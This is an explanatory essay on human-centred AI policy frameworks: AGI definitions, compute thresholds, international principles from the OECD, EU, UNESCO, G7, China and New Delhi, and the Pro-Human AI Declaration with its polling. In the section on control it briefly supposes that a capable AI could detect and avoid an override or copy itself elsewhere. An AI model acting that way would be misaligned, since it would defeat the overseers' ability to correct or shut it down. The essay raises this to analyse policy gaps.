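# Human-centred policy frameworks for AGI: principles, proposals and the duties they create

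## What does "human-centred" mean in AI policy?

Human-centred AI is artificial intelligence that people design and govern to serve human rights, human wellbeing and human control. The phrase comes from engineering. Since 2019 governments have used it, often as "human-centric", as a heading for principles, strategies and some laws on AI, and companies, campaigners and churches make similar demands. The resulting frameworks range from unenforceable statements of aims to statutes with fines. People writing these frameworks now also face systems whose makers describe them as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The drafters of 2019 mostly did not write for such systems.

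### Rights, control and wellbeing

In AI policy, "human-centred" can mean that AI must respect each person's rights and dignity. It can also mean that people must stay in charge of AI, able to understand it, overrule it and switch it off, or that AI should improve people's lives, for example by curing disease or raising incomes. These demands can go unmet in different ways. AI can violate one person's rights even if everyone else gains from it. People can lose control of a system long before it harms anyone. And because governments usually measure wellbeing as a total or an average, a policy can raise the figure and still leave some people worse off.

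Policy texts tend to combine demands for rights, wellbeing and human control. For example, under the first of the seven principles in the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, the use of AI "must not infringe upon the fundamental human rights" in the constitution and international standards, AI should expand people's abilities and let them pursue their own wellbeing, and "people must judge and decide for themselves how to use it." The principle does not rank the three demands. It uses "must" for rights and control and "should" for wellbeing, which may hint at a ranking, but two verbs in an English version are weak evidence of one.

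Ranking these demands matters when they conflict. Suppose a hospital installs a system that reads scans for cancer and lets nobody override it. The system misreads 30 scans in every 1,000, where the hospital's doctors would misread 60. It is good for wellbeing, since 30 fewer people get a wrong diagnosis, but it fails completely on control. The error rate alone doesn't show whether the system respects rights. A patient who doubts the result has nobody to appeal to, and most of the 30 errors might fall on one ethnic group.

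Now suppose the hospital lets its doctors override the machine. The word "human-centred" fits both this arrangement and the one without an override. The doctors use the override on 50 scans, correcting 15 errors but replacing 35 correct readings with wrong ones, so the total rises from 30 errors to 50. Here, giving doctors control harms patients, though it would help them if the doctors corrected more errors than they introduced. Control can also undermine rights if the doctors overrule the machine in ways that follow their own prejudices.

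The underlying disagreement is about the purpose of human control. If control is only a means to good results, the hospital should drop the override once the machine reads scans better than the doctors do. But control may also be worth having for its own sake, or as protection against failures that tests have not yet revealed, such as errors caused by a new scanner. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, insists that people must keep leadership and ultimate authority over AI systems, partly because AI alone will not cope with many complex or unfamiliar situations in the foreseeable future. That reason weakens as AI improves. The argument for control as protection holds up better, because people rely more on a more capable system, so its failures can do more damage.

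### From machine design to government policy

The engineering history helps explain the confusion. Before the Second World War, in Xu's account, people adapted to machines, and performance improved mainly through operators' skill and training. After the war, engineers began to fit machines to people by designing better controls and displays. The problem returned in the 1980s with personal computers, which their makers had designed mainly for experts. Donald Norman and others proposed a solution that became known as human-centred design. The "human" in this tradition is a user at a machine, and the designer succeeds if that user can do the task well and safely.

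Governments gave the phrase a much broader meaning. Japan's council on human-centred AI settled its Social Principles in March 2019, according to the national action plan on Global NAPs' *Japan* page. The council wanted AI to help with an ageing population, labour shortages and rural decline, and it set out three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Besides the Human-Centric Principle, its seven principles cover education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a joint heading for fairness, accountability and transparency. Much of the text is therefore a plan for adopting AI across society. Its warning about control is mostly about dependence. The council did not want people to rely too heavily on AI, or anyone to use AI to steer people's behaviour.

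The European Union's version appeared a few weeks later and put much more emphasis on rights. An expert group appointed by the European Commission presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a draft that drew more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The group's glossary defines human-centric AI as an approach that keeps human values central "by ensuring respect for fundamental rights". The full entry, which The IT Law Wiki reproduces, also covers the natural environment, other living beings and future generations. The group also included wellbeing, with the goal of "improving human welfare and freedom", and control, requiring that people who interact with AI keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". The *Comparison of AI guidelines* from Japan's Ministry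 of Internal Affairs and Communications sets that passage beside the "human-centred values" of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted its own recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

In a 2019 communication, the Commission reported that stakeholders welcomed the "practical nature" of the guidelines (reproduced in EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168*). Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues (2023) are more critical in *Human-centricity in AI governance*. They argue that policy writers borrowed a design concept without adapting it for government, and so treat citizens only as "users" and neglect questions about who holds power over the technology. They also think that human rights set only a minimum, because a system can respect every right and still do little for human flourishing. And because policy papers share no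 definition, officials cannot tell what the phrase requires of them. Sigfrids and colleagues want a broader concept that includes communities and society. That would answer the complaint about users, but the term would then cover even more interests, and the hospital would still have to choose among them.

### AGI and superintelligence

The Japanese council declined to define AI and treated it as "highly complex information systems in general". This did no harm because the document is not binding. A legislator who wants to restrict AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) must define what is restricted, because the definition determines who is breaking the law.

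Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. As 吴 explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a psychological definition: AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". It tests for this with the kinds of test that psychologists use to measure people's separate mental abilities. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that scores depth of performance separately from breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) reports that leading language models were at the first level of that scale, "Emerging AGI". Some researchers reject comparison with humans as a way to define AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman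 Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It also argues that a definition nobody can measure hardly counts as one, an objection that matters more to lawmakers.

In September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at a briefing where he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days later, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning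 between requests. 吴 argues that the lower figure is closer to the ability of the model alone, and the higher one to that of a whole optimised system. A law with a capability test would have to specify which of the two the test should measure.

An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had tied a contractual trigger to AGI, but Brockman told reporters that this link was gone, so he could be vague about the term. Legislators are now proposing much heavier consequences. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill that the US Congress has not passed, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who try to get round the bill's bans. They define superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This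 is very close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI. Yet Sanders's office described the bill as covering systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. A system exactly as capable as a well-educated adult might therefore be banned under the first wording but not the second.

### Who has to do what

A developer, which EU law calls a "provider", builds a model or system. A deployer uses the system in its own work, as an employer, a public body or the hospital above would. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to check on developers and deployers and act on what it finds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds the end user who types the request and the firm that retrains somebody else's model or builds tools around it. One company can have several of these roles. The hospital's patient has none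 of them, but is affected by the system's errors.

The division matters because each party controls a different part of the result. Only the developer can build an override into the scan reader. The hospital decides whether doctors have the time and authority to use it. Without a regulator, people outside the two organisations might never find out that doctors lack that time or authority. Japan's council wrote that the "appropriate stakeholders" should answer for the consequences of AI "depending on the nature of the problem", which leaves open who they are.

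Policy statements also differ in how binding they are. "People should be able to overrule AI" is a principle, which sets an aim but leaves the means open. If a developer announces that every medical system it sells will have an override, it has made a voluntary commitment. Customers and journalists can complain if the developer removes the override, but no court or regulator can enforce the promise itself. A misleading promise may still break consumer law. Providing the override becomes a binding duty when a law requires a named party to do it and sets a consequence, such as a fine, for failing to.

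Japan's Social Principles are of the first kind, and the OECD lists them as "Non-binding" in its database entry *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025). Most rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, also lack legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The careful definitions are mostly in guidance and strategy papers.

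### Why laws count computing power

Legislators in the EU and California avoided the dispute over AGI by counting training compute instead. This is the number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP, that a developer uses to adjust a model's internal numbers, or parameters, until its outputs fit the training data. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

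That figure is also the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, and places extra duties on its developer. California sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶, so a model at 3 × 10²⁵ is above the EU's threshold but below California's. A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶, for reporting to the federal government, until a new administration revoked the order.

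Governments chose compute because they cannot directly measure the capabilities they worry about, and more training compute has generally produced more capable models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that compute is also quantifiable and detectable, and that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that a compute threshold allows early intervention, because a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts the relief for smaller developers among a threshold's main attractions, since training runs below it escape the regulatory burden.

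However, compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, developers go from the EU's threshold to California's in about 20 months. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute and stay under the threshold. The European Commission can revise the EU figure without full parliamentary approval, which helps if it does so often enough. Revisions would not prevent false reporting, because regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

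A harder problem is that models now gain ability after training, by spending more computation on each answer. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try many times. The second model would fall below both thresholds. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes scoring models on a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and of the compute they use when answering. But the compute used when answering depends on how each customer runs the model, so a developer could not know it in advance. Ansari concludes that training thresholds work as a first screen but are not enough on their own, which seems right.

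Even a perfect threshold would identify only the models with the greatest general capability. If the developer of the hospital's scan reader trained it only for that task, the training would use far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A law that protects the hospital's patients therefore has to start from how the hospital uses the scan reader.

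## Which principles have governments agreed on?

Most governments endorsed statements of principle on AI before they had any law on it. The main statements come from the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 (a group of seven large rich democracies), China, and an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines are included here for their influence, although no government signed them. None of these texts has legal force. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, by contrast, is designed to bind the states that join it. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe describes it as the first of its kind.

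### The OECD principles and the EU's seven requirements

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. A month after ministers adopted it, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles that drew on it. The OECD's five principles cover inclusive growth and wellbeing, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. The Recommendation also advises governments to fund research, share data and computing, adapt regulation, prepare workers and cooperate across borders.

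The OECD addresses most of the principles to "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, including both the developer of the hospital's scan reader and the hospital itself. AI actors should tell people when they are dealing with AI, keep records that let others trace a decision, and give anyone a system harms enough information to challenge its output. This would only partly help the patient who doubts a scan result, because the OECD does not ask anyone to set up a procedure for hearing the challenge.

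In 2024 the OECD added a clause on control to its Recommendation on AI. If a system risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour", mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that it can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned". The principles on transparency and accountability assign duties to AI actors, but this clause doesn't specify who should provide the mechanisms, so a developer and a hospital using its system could each assume the other is responsible for the override. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. The OECD lists no revision after May 2024.

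The EU expert group wrote for the organisations that build and use AI. Its seven requirements are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability. Most of these are also in the OECD's list, but the group said more about how to meet them. It described three forms of oversight, in which a person can intervene in every decision ("human-in-the-loop"), monitor the system as it runs ("human-on-the-loop"), or decide when and how to use it at all ("human-in-command"). The choice matters because a hospital that lets no doctor override a machine's reading of a scan could argue that its managers are still in command, since they chose the machine and can remove it. The group finished a checklist for organisations in July 2020 and then disbanded,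 and the Commission moved on to legislation.

### UNESCO's limits on use

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has the widest backing of these texts. By UNESCO's count, 193 member states adopted it by acclamation. The United States was not a member at the time and took part in the drafting as an observer, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021).

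UNESCO addressed its text mainly to states and set firmer limits than the OECD did. AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them better or worse as a result. States should also ensure that a human being always bears ultimate responsibility, and should never give an AI system legal personality. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, life-and-death decisions should not, "as a rule", pass to AI systems.

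These limits are hard to apply. A patient can die if an AI system misses a tumour on a scan, but the hospital could say that the system only reads images and that doctors decide on treatment. That defence is weak if doctors are not allowed to overrule the system's reading. The words "as a rule" also allow exceptions, which UNESCO does not list.

The wide backing for UNESCO's guidelines is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. When a conference adopts a text by acclamation, no delegation has to record a vote. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reports that Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the guidelines, called social scoring and mass surveillance invasive but did not name any country or company that practised them. Governments that run large surveillance systems could therefore support the guidelines with little risk to themselves.

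### A code for developers and a form to fill in

The G7's October 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is aimed at a much smaller group, the developers of the most advanced models. Its eleven voluntary actions include testing for risks before and after release, publishing what a model can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and labelling AI-generated content. Other actions concern research priorities, technical standards, personal data and copyright.

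The G7 was more specific than the OECD about severe dangers. Its code says developers should consider whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or interfere with critical infrastructure. They should also consider the risk of models copying themselves or "training other models". The code says little about human-centred AI. It puts "human-centricity" at the end of a list of values and doesn't define it, although the G7 (2023) spoke of "keeping humankind at the center" in the statement that welcomed the code. The code uses "must" only once, about states' existing obligations under human rights law. It says that developers "should" act or "are encouraged to" do so.

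The G7 also promised to develop ways of monitoring developers, and the result is a questionnaire that the OECD runs. It started in February 2025 with 39 questions, by Brookings's count, and the first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In those reports, the OECD found that organisations' methods of assessing risk varied as much as the risks they worried about.

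A second version, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, followed in May 2026. It has 31 numbered questions, many with tick boxes, and marks which ones suit model developers, application developers and deployers. One new question is about how an organisation decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable"; those without formal thresholds may describe their decision process instead. Another concerns AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own using software tools. Respondents tick the controls they apply, such as human approval for sensitive actions or limits on which tools an agent may use. The last box is "Not currently implemented", so a company with no controls over its agents can still complete the form honestly and in full. The OECD also added questions based on promises AI companies made in New Delhi to publish statistics on how people use their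 models and to test the models in neglected languages.

Under the rules on the OECD's reporting site, organisations attest that their reports are accurate to the best of their knowledge. Nobody audits the answers before publication. The OECD has stressed that listing an organisation does not certify it, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes. An organisation must also be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD principles, which excludes Chinese developers. More than 50 organisations promised to use the new version, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and a preparatory school, according to the OECD (2026). Google and Anthropic had pledged to take part in the first round but were not on the list published at the launch, although organisations can join at any time.

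### "People-centred" AI in Beijing and New Delhi

China offered its own text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in the same month as the G7 code. It calls for "a people-centered approach" aimed at "increasing the wellbeing of humanity". It asks developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, to let others review and trace it, and to keep it under human control. It also opposes discrimination and the illegal collection of personal data. Much of this would fit in the OECD principles.

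The main difference is who holds the rights. China's initiative refers to the "rights and interests of humanity" and of "various groups", but never uses the phrase "human rights". It is much more explicit about states. All countries, whatever their "social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. This principle offers little protection to citizens whose own government uses AI against them. *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025) likewise finds that China stressed equitable rights to AI development, while the EU concentrated on regulation.

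The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs develops the part about access. Its thirteen points cover digital infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy, adoption in industry and public services, and help for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessments, a testing system and ways of tracing AI services, but sets no deadline and names no body to do the work. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement founding a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. It adheres to "the people-centered principle", according to the ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil and Cuba among the founders. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds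 Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Vietnam and Iran were among those that signed two weeks later.

President Xi Jinping's speech at the time gives an idea of what the principle means in practice. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries an AI weather-warning system, according to People's Daily's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). These measures benefit people but don't give anyone a claim against a developer or deployer.

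The New Delhi declaration brought the rival camps together. Its 92 endorsers are 90 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The declaration closed the fourth summit in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The text opens with the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" and covers affordable access, skills, science, energy use and economic growth.

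The drafters left out most of the difficult issues to get those signatures. The declaration does not mention human rights or human oversight. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in several places the signatories merely "take note" of an initiative. Its section on secure AI supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks". Of the three demands that "human-centred" can combine, the declaration keeps only wellbeing.

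### What the surveys counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) tried to measure agreement on AI ethics in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* by comparing 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies. They labelled the passages that expressed an ethical value and grouped the labels under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

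Only 34 documents mentioned freedom or autonomy, and only 13 mentioned dignity, although the EU expert group and Japan's council put these values near the centre of their definitions. The low counts make it harder to argue that the world has agreed on human-centred AI.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) sorts 47 principles from a smaller set of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. All 36 documents address fairness and non-discrimination, while 69 percent address human control of technology. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2023) identifies 17 recurring principles in 200 documents, and transparency is again the most common.

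All three surveys therefore found a common vocabulary, and the result holds when the sample and coding change. It is weaker evidence that many bodies reached the same view independently. The G20 took its principles from the OECD, and the G7 based its code on the same principles, so a count of documents partly measures copying. A count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a detailed requirement. Jobin and colleagues themselves found that documents using the same principle differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out.

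### What does "fairness" mean?

Fairness is a good test of the consensus because it was the only theme that Fjeld and colleagues found in every document. The OECD lists it with non-discrimination, equality and social justice but does not define it. The EU expert group defined it as sharing benefits and costs justly, keeping people free from unfair bias, and enabling them to contest decisions and obtain redress. UNESCO added that everyone should have access to the benefits of AI, and that technologically advanced countries owe solidarity to the least advanced.

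China's initiative uses fairness to mean non-discrimination between people, and also demands "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". An action can violate one of these principles without violating the other. If one country stopped selling advanced AI chips to another, the ban would violate the initiative's idea of equality between states, because the text opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The ban would raise no obvious question of fairness under the OECD's principles, which concern how AI actors treat people. If a government used an accurate system to watch its own citizens, the OECD's and UNESCO's texts would provide grounds for objecting, but the principle of equality between countries would not.

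Governments agree on one case. The hospital's scan reader would be unfair under the OECD, EU, UNESCO, G7 and Chinese texts if it made most of its errors on one ethnic group. But governments don't agree on how to measure that unfairness.

Suppose a machine that reads scans finds 90 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy patients in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, 100 people have cancer. The machine flags 90 of them and 90 healthy people, so half its flags are correct. In the other group, only 20 people have cancer. The machine flags 18 of them and 98 healthy people, so about 16 percent of its flags are correct. The machine treats the groups equally if the standard is equal error rates, but not if a flag should mean the same thing for every patient. None of the texts specifies which standard to use, and a developer cannot meet both when the groups' cancer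 rates differ, unless the machine is perfect.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, found the same problem among the organisations that write technical standards. They have no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency, and some of their standards have become disconnected from the values behind them. Engineers work from standards, so if the standards don't define fairness either, each developer will decide for itself what it means.

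### Control, and the silence on AGI

Human control matters more than fairness for AGI, and the texts differ on it even more.

| Text | Who should act | What it asks for on human control |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | AI actors, for oversight; nobody named for the override | Safeguards such as human oversight; a way to override, repair or shut down a harmful system, "as appropriate" |
| EU expert group | Organisations that build or use AI | A person in the loop, on the loop or in command |
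| UNESCO recommendation | Mainly states | People may hand over control in limited contexts, but never responsibility; as a rule, no life-and-death decisions by AI |
| G7 code | Developers | No clause on overriding or shutting down a system |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023 initiative | Research and development bodies | AI "always remains under human control" |
| India's Ministry of External Affairs, New Delhi declaration | Nobody | Nothing |

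China's wording is the strictest because it allows no exceptions. It is also the least practical, because it includes no method for keeping control and no way to tell when a developer has lost it. The phrase "human control" also does not specify which humans are meant, and a user, a company's engineers or a state could each control a system against the wishes of the other two. UNESCO's wording is more realistic about delegation, since it would let a hospital rely on a machine that reads scans better than doctors do, provided that an identifiable person is still accountable for the result.

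The OECD principles, the G7 code, both Chinese texts and the New Delhi declaration do not mention AGI or superintelligence. The closest UNESCO came was a warning that AI could in the long run challenge people's sense of their own agency. The EU expert group did name AGI, in a footnote to a short passage on long-term concerns, but added that many people considered it unrealistic. That was a common view in 2019, but leaving out AGI was harder to excuse by February 2026, when governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

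Most of the principles would still apply to an AGI system, because the OECD defines an AI system broadly enough to include one, but people might not be able to follow them. The OECD's override clause assumes that an installed override will work. A highly capable system might detect the attempt to override it and avoid it, or might already have copied itself elsewhere. Of these texts, the G7's comes closest to addressing recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little human direction. It mentions self-replication and models that train other models, but the G7 asks developers only to devote attention to the risk "as appropriate".

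The reporting form goes a little further by asking whether an organisation has set capability thresholds, for instance for "dangerous advanced autonomy", that require extra safeguards once a model reaches them. But each organisation picks its own threshold, and may have none. In signing these texts, governments did not agree on a level of capability at which development should stop, or on who would have the authority to stop it. The OECD's committee has until May 2029 to report on whether the OECD's principles are still relevant.

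## What do campaigners, unions and the Catholic Church ask for?

On 4 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology, released the Pro-Human AI Declaration, proposed by an American coalition. One of its 33 principles is that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Governments had not included a point at which AI development should stop in their own principles. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, had already published a more technical plan in 2025, with numerical limits on computing. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to AI. None of these texts binds a developer, but some of their demands are worded almost like laws.

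### Who wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration?

The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. It proposes controllable AI tools instead. The declaration then lists seven principles on keeping humans in charge, six on concentration of power, seven on children and human relationships, six on liberty, and seven on the responsibility of AI companies.

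The declaration calls only human control "non-negotiable", so it ranks control more clearly than Japan's Social Principles did. People may delegate decisions to AI, but they should have the authority and capacity to override it. A hospital that didn't let doctors overrule its AI scan reader would fail this standard even if the AI made half as many errors as the doctors.

Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that FLI drafted the text in a series of workshops and finished it after a meeting in New Orleans. According to Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, about 90 people attended, and they didn't know who else was coming until they entered the room. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organisers. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers,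 could not attend but helped with the drafting. Even the least popular position had the approval of 94 percent of those present, which is high for such a mixed group, although FLI had chosen whom to invite.

Nobody from the AI industry was invited. In 2017 FLI had organised a similar set of principles at Asilomar in California, whose supporters included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and staff from Google. FLI's Emilia Javorsky told Nguyen that excluding the industry this time was "a very deliberate design choice". She had noticed that companies came to dominate the discussion at other meetings because of their size and money. The choice probably made the text stronger, but it also meant that fewer people in the room knew from experience what a developer can build or measure, which weakened a few of the principles.

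The declaration's website now lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. They include Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Mustafa Suleyman is a more surprising signatory. He ran consumer AI at Microsoft when he told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025) that the company would stop work on any system that "has the potential to run away from us". Ekō, a campaign group, is trying to collect a million signatures from the public through its *Pro Human Declaration* page.

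Signing the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) commits people to little. In the version first issued, only FLI puts its name to the preamble, and signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, one of the first organisations to sign, added that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Bannon's and Rice's signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would support the same bill.

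### Which of the 33 principles could become law?

Roughly a dozen of the 33 principles are nearly ready to be written into a statute, because they describe a specific act and a court could tell whether somebody had done it. The table shows five of them, with the details that legislators would have to supply.

| Principle | Who would have the duty | What a law would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch for powerful AI systems | Nobody named | Which systems are "powerful", and how quickly "promptly" is |
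| Labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work | Nobody named | Whether the developer or the publisher adds the label, and what happens if a person edits the content |
| Tests of chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts | Nobody named | Which tests, what counts as failing, and who decides |
| Liability for defects, misrepresented capabilities and inadequate safety controls | Developers and deployers | How they share the cost, and how long victims have to sue |
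| Criminal penalties for harm to children or catastrophic harm | Company executives | Which systems aimed at children are "prohibited", and what an executive must have known |

The two liability principles are the closest to law because they name the people responsible. The chatbot tests need the most work because a developer can change a chatbot every week, and a law would have to specify which changes require a new test. FLI compares the tests to drug trials, which don't have this problem because a drug stays the same after a regulator approves it. The declaration is also fairly specific in its refusal of legal personhood for AI, its right to correct and delete personal data, and its ban on government bailouts of AI companies.

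Other principles state only an aim, such as that companies should share the benefits of AI "broadly", create "authentic value" and empower their users rather than "enfeeble" them. A court could not tell from these words how much sharing is enough. Left and right also agree most easily on these principles, since a socialist and a libertarian can both support shared prosperity and have opposite policies in mind.

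A few principles look precise but are hard to carry out. The declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence but does not define the term or specify who would announce that scientists have reached a consensus. The Sanders and Casar bill does attempt a definition. Another principle requires that people be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Yet Aguirre himself thinks researchers understand the inside of a large model little better than they can read thoughts by looking at a brain. Taken literally, the principle would rule out the models that companies sell today. A weaker version, requiring developers to keep records of what a system did and who approved its use, would be practical.

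### What the poll measured

FLI and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely US voters about the principles on 19 and 20 February 2026. The respondents came from online panels, and the pollsters weighted the answers to match the electorate, including how it voted in 2024. The margin of error is 4.7 points.

The first part of the survey described in Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) asked respondents which statement they agreed with more in each of six pairs. In the last and broadest pair, Statement A combined human control, limits on concentrated power, protection of children and families, privacy and corporate accountability. Statement B favoured fast progress, few rules and narrow liability, with markets deciding what works. Eighty percent chose A, 10 percent chose B and 10 percent were not sure. The other five pairs each covered one part of the declaration,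 and support for the declaration's position ranged from 69 percent on concentrated power to 77 percent on human control.

Statement A contains at least five policies. Someone who cares about children but dislikes strict liability would probably still choose it, because Statement B includes nothing about children. The declaration's website reports that 73 percent "want children protected from manipulative AI", but the statement those people chose also covered friendship, faith, chatbot testing and labels.

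In the second part, respondents rated the principles one at a time on a five-point scale, with no opposing statement. Forty-five percent strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, 24 percent somewhat agreed and 9 percent disagreed. Another 24 percent were not sure, compared with 13 to 18 percent on the four neighbouring questions about control.

People who agree with a ban may still prefer a different policy, so poll results depend heavily on the options offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll that made 1,007 likely voters choose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and each of two alternatives. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation at all by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. This ban was broader than FLI's, so the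 two polls do not contradict each other.

Both polls are good evidence that most American voters, in both parties, want some binding rules. According to Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 73 percent of Trump voters and 89 percent of Harris voters chose the broad Statement A. In June, 86 percent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful systems. The polls are poor evidence of which rules people want or how much they would give up to get them. FLI's Statement B warned that heavy rules would reduce the benefits of AI but did not estimate the loss.

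### What the unions added

Only one of the 33 principles mentions work. Under it, decisions about how AI transforms work and society should have "democratic support", but workers get no separate say. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an affiliate of the main US union federation, signed the declaration but attached a statement that "work is an essential element of human dignity". The institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

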